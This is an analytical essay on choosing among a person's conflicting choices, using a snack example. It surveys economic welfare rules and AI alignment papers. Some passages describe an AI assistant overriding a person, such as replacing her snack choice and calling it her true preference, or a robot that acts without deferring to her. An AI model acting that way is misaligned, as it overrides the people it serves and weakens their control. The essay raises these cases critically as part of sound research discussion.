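Even a company with good intentions and complete records would need a rule for deciding which of a user's conflicting choices to follow. It couldn't derive that rule from the records, because the rule is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. Economists have proposed several rules since the 2000s, mostly for judging whether a policy makes people better off. AI researchers now face the same problem, and some doubt that a system should aim to satisfy people's preferences at all.

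A choice between two snacks shows how the rules differ. In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira imagines Norah, who picks an apple when she orders a snack for the following week but a Snickers bar when the day comes. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to workers in Amsterdam, many of whom behaved like Norah. According to Ferreira, between 62% and 82% of the workers who chose fruit in advance switched to an unhealthy snack on the day, depending on how hungry they were likely to be when they made each choice.

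### Trusting only choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, hold that the choices of someone like Norah should guide whoever acts for her simply because they are her choices. They do not try to find out what she really wants. Under their rule, x is better for a person than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Norah has chosen each snack over the other, so neither is better for her. If she has never chosen a stale biscuit when fruit was on offer, fruit is better for her than the biscuit.

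Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of a choice as an ancillary condition, meaning a circumstance that may affect what people choose but isn't part of what they get. Calling fruit chosen a week ahead and fruit chosen on the day two different options might remove the conflict, but they argue that the rule is meant for someone who has to choose on Norah's behalf. Nobody else can give her "chocolate that Norah picks today", so her own choices would offer no guidance under that description. The colour of a car can be part of an option because it is the same whoever picks it.

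The rule handles circular choices well. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, but takes A when offered all three. Because they chose A while C was available, C no longer counts as better than A. The other two rankings still hold, and A is the only option that nothing else beats. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking is never circular, provided the record covers every finite set of options. They also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs will sometimes overrule a choice the person made.

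The drawback is that many pairs of options stay unranked, and observing more choices can only increase their number. If someone takes fruit on 999 days and chocolate on one, the two are unranked. Smoking ranks above abstaining for a smoker who lights up every day, but if the smoker throws the packet away one evening, that pair becomes unranked too.

The rule is especially weak over long periods. Bernheim and Rangel apply it to people who discount everything later than today by an extra factor, on top of ordinary discounting. If this factor is 0.95 and two benefits would both arrive in 30 days, their theorem ranks one above the other only if it is worth more than 4.4 times as much. If both would arrive in a year, it has to be worth over 100 million times as much. The theorem counts every possible series of decisions, including those in which the person expects to give in to temptation later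 and so settles for a smaller benefit that they can lock in today. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving.

A partial ranking can still be useful. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Other students, who had to choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. If one person had both valuations, selling her mug for $8 would make her better off and selling it for $2 would make her worse off. A system that sold things for her could accept $8 and refuse $2, but it would have to ask her about an offer of $5.

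### Discarding some of the choices

Bernheim and Rangel suggest first discarding choices that people made without properly understanding their options, so that more pairs of options can be ranked. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. Nobody would infer from this that they wanted to be hit. In a less obvious example, someone picks x after hearing the options described and y after getting part of the description in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide to what the person prefers.

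Norah can see both snacks each time. An analyst who thinks hunger impairs her judgement will discard the choice she made on the day, which leaves fruit as the better snack. Another may think she couldn't imagine a week ahead how hungry she would be, and discard the earlier choice, which leaves chocolate. Bernheim and Rangel describe both positions and say that we can't tell from her choices which is right.

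They do take a side on addiction. They argue from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. Choices made near those cues therefore rest on faulty forecasts, and earlier commitments are a better guide. By this argument, a smoker's decision at breakfast not to buy cigarettes counts for more than accepting one from a friend that evening. This is a reasonable way to use evidence other than choices, but it requires evidence that something has gone wrong in the brain, so it doesn't cover choices influenced by ordinary hunger at four in the afternoon.

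### Modelling the mistake

Other economists prefer to specify how people go wrong before inferring what they want. In 2012 Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant proposed listing, for each true ranking a person might have, all the distorted rankings it could lead them to act on. An analyst then keeps only the true rankings that could have produced the recorded choices. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti also favour this approach and, as Ferreira notes, criticise Bernheim and Rangel for working without an explicit model of how people decide.

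Read and van Leeuwen's model fits Norah. In their example, fruit gives 25 points of benefit immediately and 200 later, while chocolate gives 100 immediately and 100 later. Any benefit that isn't immediate counts for half.

| | Fruit | Chocolate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | (25 + 200)/2 = 112.5 | (100 + 100)/2 = 100 | Fruit |
| On the day | 25 + 200/2 = 125 | 100 + 100/2 = 150 | Chocolate |
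| Without the halving | 225 | 200 | Fruit |

If the halving is her mistake, fruit is better for her, and an assistant using this model would order fruit and not change the order.

A different model fits the same two choices and gives the opposite answer. Suppose fruit is always worth 10 points to Norah, and chocolate is worth 12 when she is hungry and 6 when she isn't. When she orders, just after lunch, she can't fully imagine being hungry, so she expects chocolate to be worth 9, halfway between 6 and 12, and chooses fruit. When the snack arrives she is hungry and correctly prefers chocolate, so in this model the order was the mistake.

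Read and van Leeuwen's experiment gives some evidence about which model is closer to the truth. They had two of the four groups make both choices at the same time of day, so that people's appetite would be about the same each time. In every group, at least 62% of the people who had chosen fruit switched, so failing to imagine hunger can't be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show that the halving is a mistake. Norah might appreciate chocolate properly only when it is in front of her, in which case her plan undervalued it.

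Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who also favour modelling people's mistakes, accept that choices alone can't identify preferences. The approach works best where people agree on what counts as an error. If someone accepts poor odds to bet on tails after a run of heads, almost everyone would blame a false belief about coins rather than a fondness for tails, but there is no such agreement about which snack choices are mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel add that a utility function that reproduces someone's choices only restates them, so it can't show which of two conflicting choices was wrong.

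### The ranking that needs the fewest swaps

In 2015 Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed a rule that needs no theory of why people make mistakes. For each possible ranking, an analyst looks at every choice and counts one swap for each available option ranked above the one chosen. If the ranking is fruit, nuts, chocolate and Norah is offered all three, taking chocolate counts as two swaps and taking nuts counts as one. The rule takes the ranking with the fewest swaps across all her recorded choices as the best guide to what she wants.

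Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's rule, this one nearly always produces an answer, and a single odd choice hardly affects it. With only two options, it picks the one she chose more often. That is the right result if people choose what is better for them more often than not, however irregular their mistakes are.

The smoker who wants to quit doesn't meet this condition, and Norah may not either. Suppose an app records one order a week and also lets her change her snack on each of the five working days. If she orders fruit every week and switches to chocolate every day, ranking chocolate first requires one swap a week and ranking fruit first requires five. The app will learn to order chocolate. If the company instead asked her to order each day's snack separately, it would record five choices of each kind and the two would tie. Norah's behaviour is the same either way, so the ranking depends on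 how often the company asks each question, as it did when Bradley–Terry scores were fitted to circular choices.

### What people would choose on reflection

Another proposal is to ask what people would choose if they had full information, paid attention, reasoned without limits and had complete self-control. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this standard to argue that a cafeteria should put the healthier food where customers will notice it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the approach preference purification, because it tries to remove the effects of mistakes and satisfy the remaining preferences.

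It works well in some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity has made a mistake, because nobody doubts that it would prefer the lower price. But they object that Norah's case has no option that is clearly better in this way. She already knows what apples and chocolate taste like and what they do to her health. Complete self-control would help her keep to a decision, but she would still have to decide which to eat.

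In their view, purification assumes a rational agent inside a psychological shell that keeps it from acting on its clear preferences. Its defenders describe the shell in detail but take the inner agent's rationality for granted. If people's preferences come from the same psychology as their supposed mistakes, removing the mistakes may not leave a complete ranking. Even Norah's order for next week may not come from such an agent. Read and van Leeuwen found that people who ordered when hungry chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who ordered after lunch.

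Purification can also disguise paternalism. Infante and colleagues compare it with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child is not making a mistake, because chocolate really is pleasant. If an assistant replaces Norah's chocolate with an apple and tells her that the apple is what she truly wanted, it is harder to argue with than a parent who simply says no.

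Defenders have replied that the inner agent is unnecessary. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and argues that purification needs only the second. An analyst could then look for the preferences that best fit the rest of what Norah thinks and wants, without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology, but it helps with the snack only if her other attitudes favour one of her choices. An LSE blog post points out that desires for health and for tasty food are often vague, and that there may be several acceptable ways to trade them off. Norah may have made one acceptable trade-off last week and another today, so there may be no mistake to remove.

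Ferreira's method is to ask Norah herself rather than guess what an ideal Norah would want. Once both choices are in the past, an observer asks her whether she would want herself to make each one again, and counts only those she confirms. In Ferreira's example, she confirms the chocolate but not the apple, so chocolate is better for her. Such answers can often differ from behaviour. In a survey of 929 people that Ferreira cites, what people thought they would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose 28% of the time.

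This method handles changes of mind better than Bernheim and Rangel's. Suppose Norah used to order pork chops but switched to a vegetable roast when she decided that animals shouldn't suffer. Bernheim and Rangel's rule still counts her old orders, so it doesn't rank the two dishes, but she would now confirm only the roast. Ferreira takes no position on whether smoking or quitting is better for someone who smokes but says she wants to quit. He recommends leaving cigarettes legal and offering free consultations to people who want to stop. A shopping assistant could similarly fill a smoker's cigarette order and offer to book an appointment at a clinic.

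Norah has to answer at some particular time, and her answer may depend on when she is asked. Bernheim and Rangel consider asking people in advance which of their choices should count, but object that the answer is itself a choice made at a distance from the chocolate. It can't show whether choices made at a distance are the ones to trust. Asking which of her answers should count raises the same problem, as does each further question of this kind. Ferreira's question comes afterwards, when Norah may feel guilty or pleasantly full. Ferreira accepts that such answers can also depend on wording, as people's second thoughts about lotteries seemed to.

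### Sen's doubts about reading choices

All these rules start from recorded choices. Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that choices are much harder to interpret than economists had assumed. An observer who doesn't know why someone chose an option can't tell whether they thought it was better for them. Sen's dinner guest, for example, leaves the last apple out of politeness. Norah may have ordered fruit because she had promised a colleague that they would give up chocolate together. Sen called this kind of motive "commitment", and it can lead people to choose what they believe is worse for themselves.

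Sen also used the old story of a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which to eat. If it had eaten from one, an observer would have concluded that it considered that haystack at least as good as the other. But the donkey might have been unable to compare them and have eaten only because it was hungry. Sen thought economists exaggerated how hard it is to ask people about their reasons and underestimated how hard it is to infer those reasons from behaviour.

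Asking people why they chose something makes sense when they know their reasons. Norah would remember her promise, and an assistant that knew about it would stop treating her order as evidence about her taste in food. But people sometimes invent reasons, like the raters who defended chatbot answers they had rejected. Bernheim and Rangel reply to Sen that choices deserve respect whatever the reasons behind them. That principle makes sense for a government deciding whether to interfere with people's snacks, but it doesn't help an assistant decide which of the two to order.

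### Replacing preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply Sen's doubts to AI. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, such as health, pleasure or loyalty to a friend, which may have no common scale. In that case, a single reward function has to include trade-offs the person never made. Learning rewards from choices can still work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs, but it is unclear what a general assistant should aim for when someone's preferences change or conflict.

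Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, and that everyone affected help negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the standards of a good assistant. A good human assistant wouldn't need a complete theory of Norah's welfare. They might remind her that she had ordered fruit, ask whether she still wanted it, and then do as she said, without lecturing her about sugar every afternoon.

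This seems to describe better what people expect from help, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. A standard for good assistants would almost certainly include respecting what the person wants, and the assistant would still have to decide whether that means the order or the change of mind. The people who negotiate the standard may also give inconsistent answers. Someone who still favours preferences as the target could add that Norah probably has preferences about how an assistant should treat her lapses, and that a system could learn those too.

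Few researchers have studied these questions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers published between 2016 and 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers left values undefined and relied heavily on preferences as a proxy for them.

### Letting people say that they can't compare

A less drastic change is to keep preferences as the target but not assume they are complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one method, which is to give each option several scores. Suppose fruit scores 8 for health and 3 for pleasure, and chocolate scores 2 and 9. Neither is better on both, so a system leaves them unranked. A stale biscuit that scores 1 and 2 is worse than either on both scores, so the system can rule it out without asking.

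Being unable to compare two options differs from finding them equally good. If Norah were truly indifferent, a 5-cent discount on the apple would be enough to make her choose it. If she can't compare health with pleasure, she may still be undecided after the discount. A button marked "about the same" doesn't distinguish these cases, and most training data for chatbots comes from people who had to pick one of two answers.

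In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that forcing a sensible person to choose between options she can't compare can make her look irrational. She may pick at random and reverse her choice when the same pair comes up again. A system that assumes complete preferences will attribute the reversal to poor judgement.

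That inference can weaken her control over the system. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot can carry out a plan, leave the decision to a person, or do nothing. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of helping Norah by 1 point and a 40% chance of harming her by 1 point. Going ahead gains 0.2 points on average. If the robot leaves the decision to Norah and she judges correctly with probability q, it gains

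0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4,

which is more than 0.2 only when q is above 0.6. A robot that has seen her reverse half of her choices between snacks may put q at 0.5 and go ahead without asking, even if she could judge this plan perfectly well. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a system should represent its own uncertainty about what people want, defer to them when it is unsure, and allow for preferences that are incomplete.

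Incomparability explains random reversals better than it explains Norah's, because the workers in Amsterdam switched mostly in one direction. Perhaps the workers couldn't rank the two snacks and hunger was enough to decide their choice, which would fit the argument about vague desires. Even then, deferring to Norah when she is hungry will usually mean giving her chocolate.

### When the system helps to form the preference

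Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form preferences partly by interacting with a system, whereas every approach so far treats the system as observing preferences that exist without it. They distinguish four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Norah's wish for chocolate is an immediate want, while the order for fruit may reflect a goal of eating better or her idea of herself as a healthy person. All four layers can change, partly in response to a system's offers, reminders and questions.

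Suppose an assistant offers Norah chocolate at four every afternoon because she accepted it once. After a few months she may expect it, stop ordering fruit and say she is happy with the arrangement. Her choices no longer conflict, so chocolate is better under Bernheim and Rangel's rule if the analyst looks only at recent months. Ranking chocolate first also requires the fewest swaps, and Norah would confirm that ranking if Ferreira asked. If the assistant had offered only fruit, all three methods might just as easily have favored fruit. The experiment in which people went on using their phones less after the payments stopped suggests that people do form such habits.

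Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to regulate how a system affects people's preferences over time. They propose that any changes should be coherent, free of manipulation and based on accurate information. The person should be able to endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should leave them more able to act. An assistant built this way would check whether its own offers were changing what Norah ate, and might vary them or ask her about it.

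These conditions rule out some obvious abuses, but they don't settle whether Norah should learn to enjoy chocolate without guilt or learn to prefer fruit, since she might endorse either result once she had reached it. Relying on her endorsement also brings back the objection to preference purification, because the system she is judging has partly shaped the self that does the reflecting.

### Keeping both snacks in the drawer

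An assistant could try to avoid the decision by holding both objectives and buying both snacks. This costs little more than buying one, and Norah can decide for herself. The approach fits Krasheninnikov and colleagues' proposal that a system avoid closing off possibilities. It also fits the views of Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, who argued in 2004 that economists should care about people's opportunities to get what they want when they want it, however inconsistent those wants are.

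But keeping both options open favours the choice she makes at the last moment. If she is like most of the workers who ordered fruit, she will eat the chocolate and leave the apple. Someone who orders fruit a week ahead may want chocolate kept out of reach. The people who paid to limit their phone use were giving up an option, and an assistant that always preserved every option would have refused to help them.

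The assistant could instead ask Norah whether she wants the chocolate locked away. She will probably say yes if it asks when she places the order and no if it asks at four in the afternoon, so whoever chooses when to ask largely decides what she eats.
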